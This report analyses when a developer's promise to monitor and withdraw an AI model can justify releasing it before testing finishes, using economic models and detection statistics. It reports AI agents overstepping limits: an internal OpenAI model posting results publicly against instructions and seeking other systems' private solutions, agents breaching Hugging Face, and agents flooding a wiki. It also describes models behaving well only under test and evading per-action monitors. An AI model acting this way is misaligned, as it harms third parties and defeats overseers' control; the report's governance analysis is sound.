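# When a promise to monitor and withdraw an AI model can justify releasing it earlier

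## What a monitoring promise is and why it is offered instead of more testing

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. No developer can test for everything, and testing delays the product, so developers often release a model while some questions are still open and make a monitoring promise. This is a commitment to look for harm from the released model and to restrict, roll back or withdraw it if harm appears. A developer makes an early release when it relies on such a promise in place of tests it would otherwise have finished. The public then gets an assurance about the company's future conduct instead of the test result it might have had, and that assurance is only as good as the company's ability and willingness to notice harm and act on it.

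### An internal model that OpenAI paused

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, gives an unusually clear example. It concerns an internal model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

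OpenAI allowed limited use of the model inside the company and monitored it. The model soon did things that the company's pre-deployment evaluations, the tests run before people use a model, had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post the results of an experiment only to the company's internal Slack, but it published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. Earlier models had tended to stop and report back when they met an obstacle. This one kept trying, which gave it many more chances to do something unwanted than a short test would have. OpenAI also notes that safety controls that judge one action at a time can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved.

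OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that tracks a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, and it made the model's actions easier for users to see. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

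This is OpenAI's account of its own work. The company gives no rates, mentions no outside check, and concedes that a replayed session may not go wrong the same way twice. Even so, the episode is decent evidence that limited, monitored use can reveal failures that tests miss, and that a developer can respond by stopping.

It is much weaker evidence about public releases. The users were inside OpenAI, so a pause cut off no customers and broke no other company's product. OpenAI's systems for stopping a model also work best internally. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output across the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also treats the two settings differently. The heading for internal use is about testing alignment and watching behaviour closely, while the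 heading for external release is about protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale".

Even inside the company, stopping did not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but participants in the public contest that the experiment was part of had already read it, and six successive record entries cited it. The leak did no harm because the material was a better way to train a small language model, but dangerous material would have been just as hard to retract.

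### The case for releasing before the tests are finished

OpenAI's lesson from the episode is that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour, because test conditions never quite match real use. Release should therefore be gradual, monitored and reversible. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the general argument for this approach, which the company calls iterative deployment. The company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and with that in mind it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a long series of steps, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe, and it concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

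Whether developers can safely learn from mistakes after release depends heavily on how much more capable each model is than the last. If the increase is small, the resulting mistakes should be small enough to learn from. After a large increase, developers may discover a problem only once the release has caused serious harm. OpenAI partly accepts this. It says that future models may carry unacceptable risks, and that it might then restrict them to secure settings or trusted users, or release a model's outputs but not the model.

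Developers profit from this argument, so support from others matters. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that many harms from AI cannot be reliably anticipated before a model is in use. A model may perform differently in a new setting or once someone connects it to a web browser, and nobody can list in advance what happens when two AI systems interact. We can learn little from exam-style tests about a model's effects on a whole society.

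*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of what developers can do when a released model proves dangerous, gives three further reasons to monitor models after release. Some harms take time to build up. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. And a model can become more capable after release, as outsiders find better ways to prompt it or give it new tools, so test results that were accurate at release go out of date. This last reason applies to every model, however thoroughly its developer tested it.

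All of this supports adding monitoring to testing much more strongly than it supports replacing tests with monitoring, and OpenAI itself calls pre-deployment evaluations essential. Tests cannot find everything, but another month of them might still find more. A developer who wants to replace tests with monitoring has to show that monitoring will catch what the skipped tests would have caught, and early enough to matter, which depends on how fast harm builds up and how much of it can be undone. A developer can also choose not to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

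### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem with learning about a technology's harms by using it predates AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

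*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Those effects are now plain, but changing cars and their use is hard. The main reason is what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies adapt to the first one, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling highlight competition, another obstacle Collingridge described. Once rivals all picture the same future, they compete to get there faster and stop exploring alternatives.

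A monitoring promise is an attempt to escape the dilemma by learning from use while the model is still easy to control. Collingridge similarly thought early prediction was hopeless and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake and undo its harm, both quickly and at little expense. Apart from the GitHub post, OpenAI's internal trial comes fairly close to that standard. A public release may come close on its first day but move further from it over time, because the wide use that reveals harms also gives more people a reason to object when the developer wants to withdraw the model.

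Croy doubts that the advice works without prediction. The ability to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they will be. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of a programme to monitor air pollution, because nobody had the foresight or the means to run one. The objection goes a little too far for AI, because people who review what a model did can notice things nobody had thought to look for, as happened at OpenAI. But it does apply to developers that replace tests with monitoring. Tests are one of the main ways a developer learns what to watch for, so skipping them is likely to make its monitoring worse too.

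### What a developer can do when it finds harm

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses into five kinds:

1. Limits on users: blocking particular people or groups, or keeping access only for an approved list.
2. Limits on frequency: capping how many requests users can send, or how many people or applications can use the model.
3. Limits on capabilities: filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the text a model can take into account, or removing its freedom to set itself new tasks.
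4. Limits on uses: prohibiting high-stakes applications, or cutting the model off from web browsing and other tools.
5. Shutdown: taking the model off the market, and in the extreme case destroying it.

The first four are forms of restriction, in which the model stays available to some people for some purposes. Shutdown is withdrawal, which ends all access. Rollback falls between the two and returns users to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o model in 2025. Developers can combine these measures. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues sketch, a company finds that political operatives are misusing its model, and it cuts the number of requests allowed per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. Mild, targeted measures matter because they disrupt less, so a developer is more likely to take them on uncertain evidence than to shut down a whole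 product.

Companies have fully withdrawn AI models within days of release. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model that made things up, within three days. O'Brien and colleagues warn against taking much reassurance from these cases, because neither model had been available long enough for others to come to rely on it. They expect a company to be more hesitant to withdraw a model once other companies have built many products and services on it.

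The scheme depends on the developer controlling access to the model, usually by running it on owned or rented computers and letting users reach it over the internet. O'Brien and colleagues explicitly exclude models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are openly released. Anyone can download such weights, keep a copy and run the model, so restrictions on it become largely unenforceable. The developer can still look for harm and warn people about it, but cannot honestly promise to withdraw the model.

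### The four parts of the promise

Developers set out such commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the if-then form that many of these commitments take. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay release until certain protections are in place. A monitoring promise moves the "if" to after release. In place of the dangerous capability, it needs a trigger, a finding named in advance that obliges the developer to act and not just to consider the matter later.

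A monitoring promise protects people only if the developer detects the harm, decides to act and carries out the decision, and if something makes it keep its promise. O'Brien and colleagues instead divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Their procedure is for a developer that wants to act, and it groups the decision and the steps that follow under execution. This report separates them because a company may be well able to withdraw a model but not want to.

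A developer needs information and time to detect a harm. The detection lag is the time between when a harm starts and when the developer learns of it, and the harm continues throughout. Stein and Dunlop found that reporting of AI incidents was voluntary and patchy in 2024, and that even developers had only partial information about how people used their models.

A developer may detect a problem and still not act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI agents during an evaluation, and staff saw no need to stop it. Weeks later, according to the article, the company's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The decision to act usually rests with people who must also weigh other concerns. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group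 recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Those leaders may also be reluctant to give up on a model because of its sunk costs, the money and effort already spent that they can't recover.

Withdrawing a model is technically simple when it runs on the developer's own machines. The difficulty is that users and businesses face switching costs, meaning whatever they lose in moving to another model. Lock-in occurs when those costs are so high that people resist or avoid withdrawal.

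Before release, a developer can easily promise to withdraw a harmful model, and the promise helps win acceptance. Once customers and revenue are at stake, keeping that promise may no longer be in the company's interest. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best for the planner when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. A credible commitment is a promise that the developer will still have reason to keep at that time, or that others can make it keep. Safety frameworks partly address this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the things developers say they intend. It also lists periodic revision of the policy, so the company that made the promise can usually rewrite it.

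A monitoring promise works only if every step succeeds, so its weakest step limits its value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a serious harm, a 30 per cent chance of then deciding to withdraw the model, and a 90 per cent chance of carrying out the withdrawal. The promise then works about 24 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9), and improving only the first and last steps cannot raise that above 30 per cent. Raising the chance of deciding to withdraw from 30 to 40 per cent would bring the total to about 32 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if detection were perfect.

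Outside pressure has no separate figure in this calculation because it acts by changing the other three. A developer that expects a penalty for breaking its promise has more reason to look hard for harm, to decide on withdrawal and to keep the means of withdrawal ready. Without such pressure, the middle figure is only the chance that withdrawal suits the company at the time. Delays, unlike the probabilities, add up, and the longest matters most. Halting a model within 35 seconds of a decision barely reduces the harm if the decision comes three weeks late.

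## When releasing early and watching is better than waiting

Waiting for more tests deprives people of a sound model for some weeks, while releasing a defective one early harms people whom testing would have protected. How reliable a monitoring promise has to be depends on the size and likelihood of each loss.

### A worked example

The comparison needs eight quantities:

- p, the chance that the model has a serious defect that more testing would reveal
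- T, the number of weeks that testing would take
- b, the weekly benefit of a sound model
- h, the weekly harm of a defective one
- L, the weeks until withdrawal if the developer keeps its promise
- S, the one-off cost of withdrawal to users
- H, the weeks a defective model stays available if the developer breaks its promise
- q, the chance that the developer keeps its promise

If the developer waits, a sound model reaches people T weeks later and a defective one never reaches them. If it releases early and the model is sound, people gain T extra weeks of benefit, worth bT. If the model is defective and the developer keeps its promise, people suffer L weeks of harm and then lose the model, which costs hL + S in all. If the developer breaks its promise, they suffer hH. Multiply each outcome by its chance, and early release is better when

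(1 − p)bT > p[q(hL + S) + (1 − q)hH]

This comparison counts costs and benefits to everyone, so it identifies the best choice for the public rather than for the developer. Keeping the promise here means detecting the harm, deciding to act and withdrawing the model.

In an invented example, a model has a 5 per cent chance of being defective, and testing would take 12 more weeks. A sound model does 10 units of good a week, and a defective one does 100 units of harm. The developer withdraws a defective model after one week if it keeps its promise and leaves it available for 52 weeks if it doesn't. The expected benefit of early release, before counting harm from defects, is 0.95 × 10 × 12 = 114. With a 5 per cent chance of a defect, early release is worthwhile as long as a defective model does less than 114 / 0.05 = 2,280 units of harm on average.

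A broken promise leads to a loss of 5,200, more than twice that limit. If users lose 50 from a withdrawal, the loss under a kept promise is only 150, and the average loss falls below the limit once q is above about 0.58. If users lose 1,000 from a withdrawal, q has to be above about 0.71. The developer in the previous section's example keeps its promise about 24 per cent of the time, well below either threshold. To reach 0.58 without improving detection or execution, it would have to raise its chance of deciding to withdraw from 30 per cent to about 71 per cent.

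Once S is above 2,180, even a fully credible promise to withdraw doesn't justify early release, because a certain withdrawal after one week still results in a loss of more than 2,280. But once the defect comes to light, keeping the model in use means another 51 weeks of harm, worth 5,100, so the developer should withdraw it whenever S is below that figure. If S is between 2,180 and 5,100, the developer should not have released the model early but should withdraw it now. So even if a developer sincerely and correctly says it would withdraw a harmful model, this doesn't show that it should release the model early.

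The calculation treats testing as certain to find the defect. Suppose instead that 5 per cent is the chance of any serious defect, that 12 weeks of tests would catch only half of them, and that the missed ones do the same damage whenever the model is released. With S at 50, the required q then drops from 0.58 to about 0.13, so the case for waiting is weaker when tests miss more defects. The calculation also treats a defective model as having no benefit. If it does have some, h is the harm minus that benefit.

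A developer can also release early and finish the tests afterwards. The tests would then reveal the defect by week 12, even if monitoring missed it. With L at 12 and S at 50, the required q is about 0.74, a stricter requirement than with a one-week withdrawal. But a developer that drops the tests and also fails to notice the harm can't keep its promise to withdraw the model.

### Harm that withdrawal cannot undo

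Withdrawing a model cannot undo some harms, such as a death or people's knowledge of a dangerous method that the model explained to them. Let K be the irreversible harm that a defective model does before anyone can withdraw it. Early release then adds pK to the expected harm, whatever the value of q, because keeping the promise does not reduce K.

In the example with S at 50, a K of 1,000 raises the required q from 0.58 to about 0.78. If K is above 2,130, early release is wrong even when the developer is certain to keep its promise. Very large harms can rule out early release even when they are very unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of 1,000,000 is an expected harm of 1,000, more than eight times the value of 12 weeks of earlier access. A promise to withdraw can't justify taking a risk like that, so the developer has to make the harm less likely before release.

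Releasing a model's weights openly is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes this in an economic model that compares ways of releasing an AI model useful for both attack and defence. In the baseline, open-weight release carries a one-time irreversible cost, and access through the developer's own computers carries none. Commey also varies the cost for hosted access, since a hosted service can suffer a lasting loss too, for instance if someone breaks into the provider.

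Commey's main argument is that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. With the baseline figures, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years, so restriction leaves the attackers ahead for a time. Because attackers can find substitutes, h and K should include only harm that would not have happened anyway.

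For a short delay, though, the correction is small. At Commey's baseline rate, an attacker has only about a one-in-five chance of finding a substitute within 12 weeks, so most of the harm that early release would enable still counts against it. Casual attackers have few other ways to get such a model, so they gain even more from its release.

### When only release can reveal the harm

In the worked example, the developer can learn without exposing the public. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies the opposite case, in which nobody can learn an activity's effects until it has begun. Its main example is a merger, which a regulator can block beforehand or allow and later break up.

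Let θ be the activity's effect on society in a first period, n the length of the second period relative to the first, and c the cost of undoing the activity. If the regulator allows the activity, everyone learns θ during the first period. The regulator then undoes the activity only if the harm still to come is greater than c. The second period is therefore worth either nθ or −c, whichever is larger, and the expected value of allowing the activity is

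E[θ] + E[max(nθ, −c)]

where E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an activity is equally likely to be worth +1 or −2 per period, and that the second period is three times as long as the first. On average it does harm. But allowing it is worth 1 − c/2, so the regulator should allow it if undoing it costs less than 2. The regulator accepts the risk of one bad period in return for the chance of discovering something worth keeping.

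Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a regulator should block an activity beforehand only if it is harmful on average and undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold. That threshold rises when the effects are more uncertain or the second period is longer, so uncertainty favours release, provided that withdrawal is cheap.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren's result supports releasing models and monitoring them, but only for harms that tests can't reveal. The regulator in their model can't order more tests, so rejecting an activity means losing it permanently. In older work on irreversible decisions, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher among others, information arrives while the decision-maker waits, which makes waiting look much better. AI testing falls between these cases because it reveals some defects before release, but each further week of testing delays the model's benefits. A developer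 that relies on Ottaviani and Wickelgren's result therefore has to show that it would learn little from its remaining tests.

Their most surprising result is that a regulator should sometimes commit to never re-examining what it has approved. A firm that expects to pay for a reversal may not start, even if the activity would probably benefit society. This can happen when the firm earns most of its profit in the cases where the public gains least, since a regulator would reverse those. The best remedy is to compensate the firm for the risk of reversal. If that isn't possible, the regulator can promise to reverse only the worst outcomes, or promise no review at all.

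For AI, this argument applies to a developer that would rather keep a useful model off the market than risk having to withdraw it. It is much weaker for one that is already pushing to release before it finishes testing.

Their warning about the cost of undoing seems more relevant. When firms can influence that cost, they set it higher than is good for society, because a regulator is less likely to reverse something when doing so is costly. The article's example is Facebook, which made a break-up costlier when it began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's. Firms have particular reason to raise any part of the cost that falls on other people. In the worked example, S falls on users, so a developer could make withdrawal look unreasonable by encouraging them to depend on the model.

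### Testing before release and learning after it

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) allows for learning both before and after release, which makes its model closer to an AI developer's choice. Noisy evidence about a product arrives continuously, and everyone can see it. Gathering evidence before release costs money but harms nobody, whereas evidence after release is free but the public suffers if the product is bad.

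An ideal planner tracks the probability that the product is good. During testing, the planner abandons the product if this probability falls to a lower threshold and releases it if the probability rises to an upper one. After release, the planner withdraws the product if the probability falls to a third threshold between those two.

Releasing a product requires stronger evidence than leaving it on the market. A developer therefore can't justify releasing a model by saying that it wouldn't withdraw the model on the same evidence if it were already on the market. A product may also be too doubtful to leave in public use but still worth testing, since tests expose nobody to it.

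Henry and colleagues then replace the planner with a firm that earns the same whether its product is good or bad. Without regulation, this firm releases at once and never withdraws, so its q in the worked example is zero. The assumption about earnings suits products whose dangers customers can't judge from technical evidence. It is too pessimistic for an AI model whose faults annoy its own users, since they may leave, but it fits better when users are satisfied and the harm falls on someone else.

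One way regulators can change the firm's behaviour is liability, which makes the firm pay for as long as a bad product stays on the market. If the firm captures the whole benefit of a good product, charging it for the full harm gives the ideal result. Usually, though, much of the benefit goes to other people, so full liability makes the firm too cautious because it pays for all the harm but gets only part of the benefit. It gives up on products too early, releases good ones too late and withdraws them too soon. The best level of liability is therefore below the full harm.

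A regulator can instead commit to ordering withdrawal once the evidence is bad enough. This gives the firm a reason to test before release, however expensive testing is. If the firm released a product when the evidence was barely above the withdrawal level, the first bad news would end sales, so it wants stronger evidence first. Compared with liability that leads to withdrawal at the same point, an ordered withdrawal makes the firm keep testing doubtful products longer, because it won't have to pay for harm after release. If testing is cheap, it also makes the firm release promising products earlier.

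When the regulator controls both approval and withdrawal, the best policy depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm. Henry and colleagues give a vaccine for a new disease as an example where that share is large. In such cases they recommend lenient standards for both decisions and no liability, because the firm would otherwise abandon promising products too readily. If the share is small, they recommend ideal standards and some liability, which stops the firm from persisting with poor products whose harm it would otherwise not bear.

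The case for leniency depends both on AI models bringing large benefits to others and on developers giving up on good models too early. The benefits may well be large, but companies that compete to release models before testing is finished don't seem to need more encouragement.

Withdrawal has no cost in this model, so S is zero, although Henry and colleagues note that a cost would be easy to add. Leaving it out makes early release more attractive than it would be for an AI system that many people rely on.

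### Whether a developer will look for harm first

If the certainty of withdrawal gives firms a reason to test, a credible monitoring promise should lead to better testing. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. The more it devotes to investigation, the less likely it is to develop the product successfully. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market. It can fine the firm if it proves harm, and may have the power to ban a product without proof.

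Ideally, whoever can investigate more cheaply would do most of the investigating. But Figueroa and colleagues prove that if the rules lead the regulator to make the best decisions after release, the firm spends nothing looking for harm beforehand.

When the expected harm is small enough, the regulator leaves a product on the market as long as nobody knows how harmful it is, so the firm can only lose by finding out. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products of unknown harm, but the firm still gains nothing by investigating, because the fines that make the regulator investigate properly also take all the profit from a product that it allows.

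The two results differ mainly because of what happens to a firm that knows little about its product. In Henry and colleagues' model, a firm that releases on weak evidence is likely to face withdrawal soon, so it wants better evidence first. In the other model, knowing little often protects the firm, and where it doesn't, fines take away what the firm would gain by knowing more.

A developer that promises to withdraw a model only if there is proof of serious harm has a reason not to look very hard for that proof. If it must also restrict the model when it has too little evidence of safety, it has a reason to collect that evidence.

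Getting firms to investigate can require rules that are worse in other ways. In numerical examples by Figueroa and colleagues, a product is worth 2 in total, half of which goes to consumers. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40 per cent of its resources on looking for harm. Under the best available rules it spends none, because rules that would get it to investigate do too much damage in other ways. When the expected harm is 1.65, the best rules allow bans without proof and keep fines below profits. The firm then spends 38 per cent, close to the ideal of 43 per cent.

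Competition makes each firm investigate less, because the money might instead help it win the market. In one example, a monopolist spends 47.5 per cent of its resources on investigation. If there are two competitors, neither spends anything when the better-funded product nearly always wins. When luck matters much more, each spends about 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one discovers the harm is 52 per cent, slightly higher than with the monopolist.

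Figueroa and colleagues assume that a product does no harm while the regulator investigates it, so they leave out hL, the harm done before withdrawal. In the worked example, this harm is only 100 if withdrawal takes one week, but 1,200 if it takes 12. They also focus on products that firms can't easily modify, whereas an AI developer can often restrict or retrain a model without withdrawing it. Their result is better read as a warning about the incentive to test than as an estimate of when early release is safe.

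### Cheaper withdrawal and smaller releases

Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, compares two kinds of change to an AI product. A patch, such as a small adjustment to a model, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a move to a new underlying model, costs more and is harder to reverse. Debt can distort a company's choice between them. Buhai proves that the value lost to this distortion can't exceed the expected cost, discounted to the present, that a new owner would pay to reverse a pivot after the company defaults.

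Buhai proposes certifying reversibility. Auditors would check that a company keeps earlier versions of a model, can roll back to them, and can switch off individual features or introduce changes to a few users first. In Buhai's model, making reversal cheaper never reduces the combined welfare of the company and its customers.

The same measures would probably help a monitoring promise by shortening the time to withdrawal and reducing what users lose from it. In the worked example, cutting S from 1,000 to 50 lowers the required q from 0.71 to 0.58. But Buhai measures what a new owner pays, which may be quite different from what users lose. The welfare calculation also leaves out harm to anyone other than the company and its customers. And even if a certificate shows that a company can roll back a model, the company may not do so.

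A developer can also start with a smaller release, but this lowers the required q only if it reduces harm by more than it reduces benefit, or makes withdrawal faster or less damaging. If releasing to a tenth of the users cuts the benefit, the harm and the losses from withdrawal to a tenth, the required q stays the same.

Releasing a model early can be better than waiting if the right users get it first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest over software flaws between defenders and attackers who use the same AI. Defenders have to find a flaw, write and test a repair, send it out and wait for people to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and exploit it. Giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't help the defenders and may hurt them, but giving it to the defenders first does help. The paper cites Mozilla, which used Anthropic's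 Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

In these calculations, such a head start is best for both the defenders and the developer, even after accounting for what is lost by delaying the public release. A panel of language models estimated what each side can do, so we can be more confident in the direction of the result than in its size.

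Businesses that buy AI can similarly limit their risk by running a pilot first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a company that can deploy an AI system now, wait, or run a pilot and keep the option not to deploy. The pilot is best when enough of what the company learns will apply to later use. If the developer withdraws the model, customers still running pilots should also lose less than those who have fully deployed it.

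### Who keeps the promise in these models

None of these models includes a developer that promises to withdraw its product and later has to decide whether to do so. In Henry and colleagues' model, a regulator commits in advance to a withdrawal standard. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's, a regulator orders the reversal, and the paper deliberately excludes cases in which the firm would undo the activity itself. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, the regulator imposes the ban. Commey assumes that the developer keeps to its announced release plan, as do Landolt and colleagues.

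Even a regulator may be tempted to break its promise. Henry and colleagues recommend lenient withdrawal standards to encourage testing, but that testing is over once the product is released. A regulator that cared only about the public would then prefer the stricter, ideal standard. Their model rules out this problem, known as time inconsistency, by assumption.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren consider how anyone could enforce such a commitment. Outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reversed an approval, but they can hardly tell what standard it applied, so a promise never to review is easier to enforce than a promise to review leniently. An AI developer's promise has the same weakness. People can see whether a model is still available, but usually not whether the company's internal evidence was bad enough to require withdrawal. A precise trigger that outsiders can check is therefore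 worth more than a general promise to act on serious harm.

The case for early release depends heavily on whether the developer will keep its promise. In the worked example with S at 50, a developer that is certain to keep its promise can justify early release even if the chance of a defect is as high as 44 per cent. The limit is about 2.3 per cent with no promise, and only about 2.9 per cent if the developer keeps its promise 24 per cent of the time.

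## Detecting harm after release

Keeping a monitoring promise starts with detecting the harm, which is hardest when failures are rare or happen where the developer can't see them.

### What use reveals that tests miss

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test conversations and sees no serious failure. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3 in 100,000. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no serious failure in n conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

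Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10 million, 300 times lower than the bound. The tests then had about a 1 per cent chance of producing even one failure. But if people hold 100 million conversations a day with the released model, it would fail about 10 times a day. The developer would need 30 million clean test conversations to lower the bound to 1 in 10 million.

The rule treats tests as a random sample of real use, which they aren't. Testers who know what they are looking for can provoke a failure far more often than ordinary users would, so 100,000 targeted tests can reveal much more than the rule suggests. But testers can't target a failure they haven't thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. It adds monitoring and adversarial audits, which deliberately stress a model, and acknowledges that each method has limits.

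Some failures also become visible only when someone acts on the model's answer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows and made no backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained about the lost data. A test that stopped at ChatGPT's answer could easily have missed it.

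### A few real failures among many false alarms

Rare failures are hard to find among false alerts. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day, ten of which contain failures, and a monitor catches half of those failures but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of all conversations. Each day it produces 5 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. At five minutes an alert, checking them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. A team that could check only 1,000 alerts a day, picked at random, would find a true one about every 20 days. So even if the monitor flags a failure within seconds, the detection lag can be several weeks.

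Developers can reduce this burden by using several monitors in sequence. Suppose a slower, more accurate monitor re-examines every alert, keeps four of the five true ones and dismisses 99.9 per cent of the false ones. Staff then receive about 104 alerts a day, which two people could read, but the share of failures caught falls from 50 to 40 per cent. These figures are probably optimistic, because the second monitor is more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the first one did.

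Whether catching 40 per cent of failures is enough depends on the harm. If a model gives ten people a day the same dangerous medical advice, the developer needs to catch only one case to learn of the defect, and has a better than 99 per cent chance of doing so on the first day. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the same monitor would miss six in ten failures and might catch the rest too late. Monitoring is therefore much better at finding recurring defects than at preventing a single disaster.

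False alarms also make a monitor's published accuracy easy to misread. Sheahan tested AI models as reviewers of conversations, using a set that deliberately contained a higher share of problems than real use does. This is a sensible way to compare reviewers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than its older o3 and o1 models. But problems are much rarer in real use, so a reviewer will raise many more false alarms for each real problem there than it did in the test.

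### Which sources suit which harms

Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, can use little enough compute to run on every exchange and be fast enough to block an answer. They suit harms visible in a single exchange, such as a request for help making a weapon. They are less reliable for kinds of failure that nobody has trained them to recognise.

Detecting harm from agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, requires reviewing the whole session, as the monitor OpenAI built after its internal trial does. When that monitor pauses a session by mistake, the user can let the work continue. This spreads the checking across many users, each of whom knows what the agent was supposed to do. It doesn't help when the user is causing the harm, and users who see too many false alarms may start approving everything.

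User complaints help find mistakes that annoy or hurt people, but many users never complain. Sheahan therefore had AI reviewers search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming unhappy and judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. This narrows the search only modestly, but its great advantage is that nobody has to list the possible failures beforehand.

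Harm is harder to detect when the victim is someone other than the user. In one conversation, ChatGPT helped a user improve a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The reviewers noticed only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. Users may also enjoy behaviour that is bad for them, which is one reason OpenAI missed early warning signs about GPT-4o in 2025.

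People outside the company can notice harm that happens outside any conversation with a user. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers could find the posts and reconstruct the pages because the agents had left traces in a public place. Outsiders are much less likely to find harm inside a private company's systems.

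Incident reports that combine cases from many companies can show that a failure is not a one-off. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that public incident databases were largely unconnected. Developers that control access to their models generally looked for abuse but rarely published summaries of what they found. They also gave users few incentives to report problems. A developer that relies on incident reports may therefore wait a long time for a pattern to appear.

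### What a developer cannot see

Some business customers require the developer not to keep their data. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but the developer cannot later search old conversations for a harm it has only just learned to recognise. Sheahan's reviewers were similarly limited to conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

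Developers also sell models through other companies' clouds and apps. Stein and Dunlop point out that the company that hosts a model, the company that builds an app on it, the app's users and the people affected hold different information. The developer may lack the records it needs, and Pratt and Tanjaya note that privacy rules and competition may stop an app's owner from sharing them. If a model runs on a customer's own machines, the developer may learn only what the customer chooses to report. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer may not know who is using the model. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracked the use of open models.

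These gaps reduce the share of failures that the developer catches. If it can see 60 per cent of use and its monitor catches half of the failures there, it catches 30 per cent overall. Suppose it detects no failures in a day of 100 million conversations. The effective sample is only 30 million, so by the rule of three this result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 10 million, or 10 failures a day. This calculation assumes that failures are equally common in the use the developer can't see, and deliberate misuse may well be more common there.

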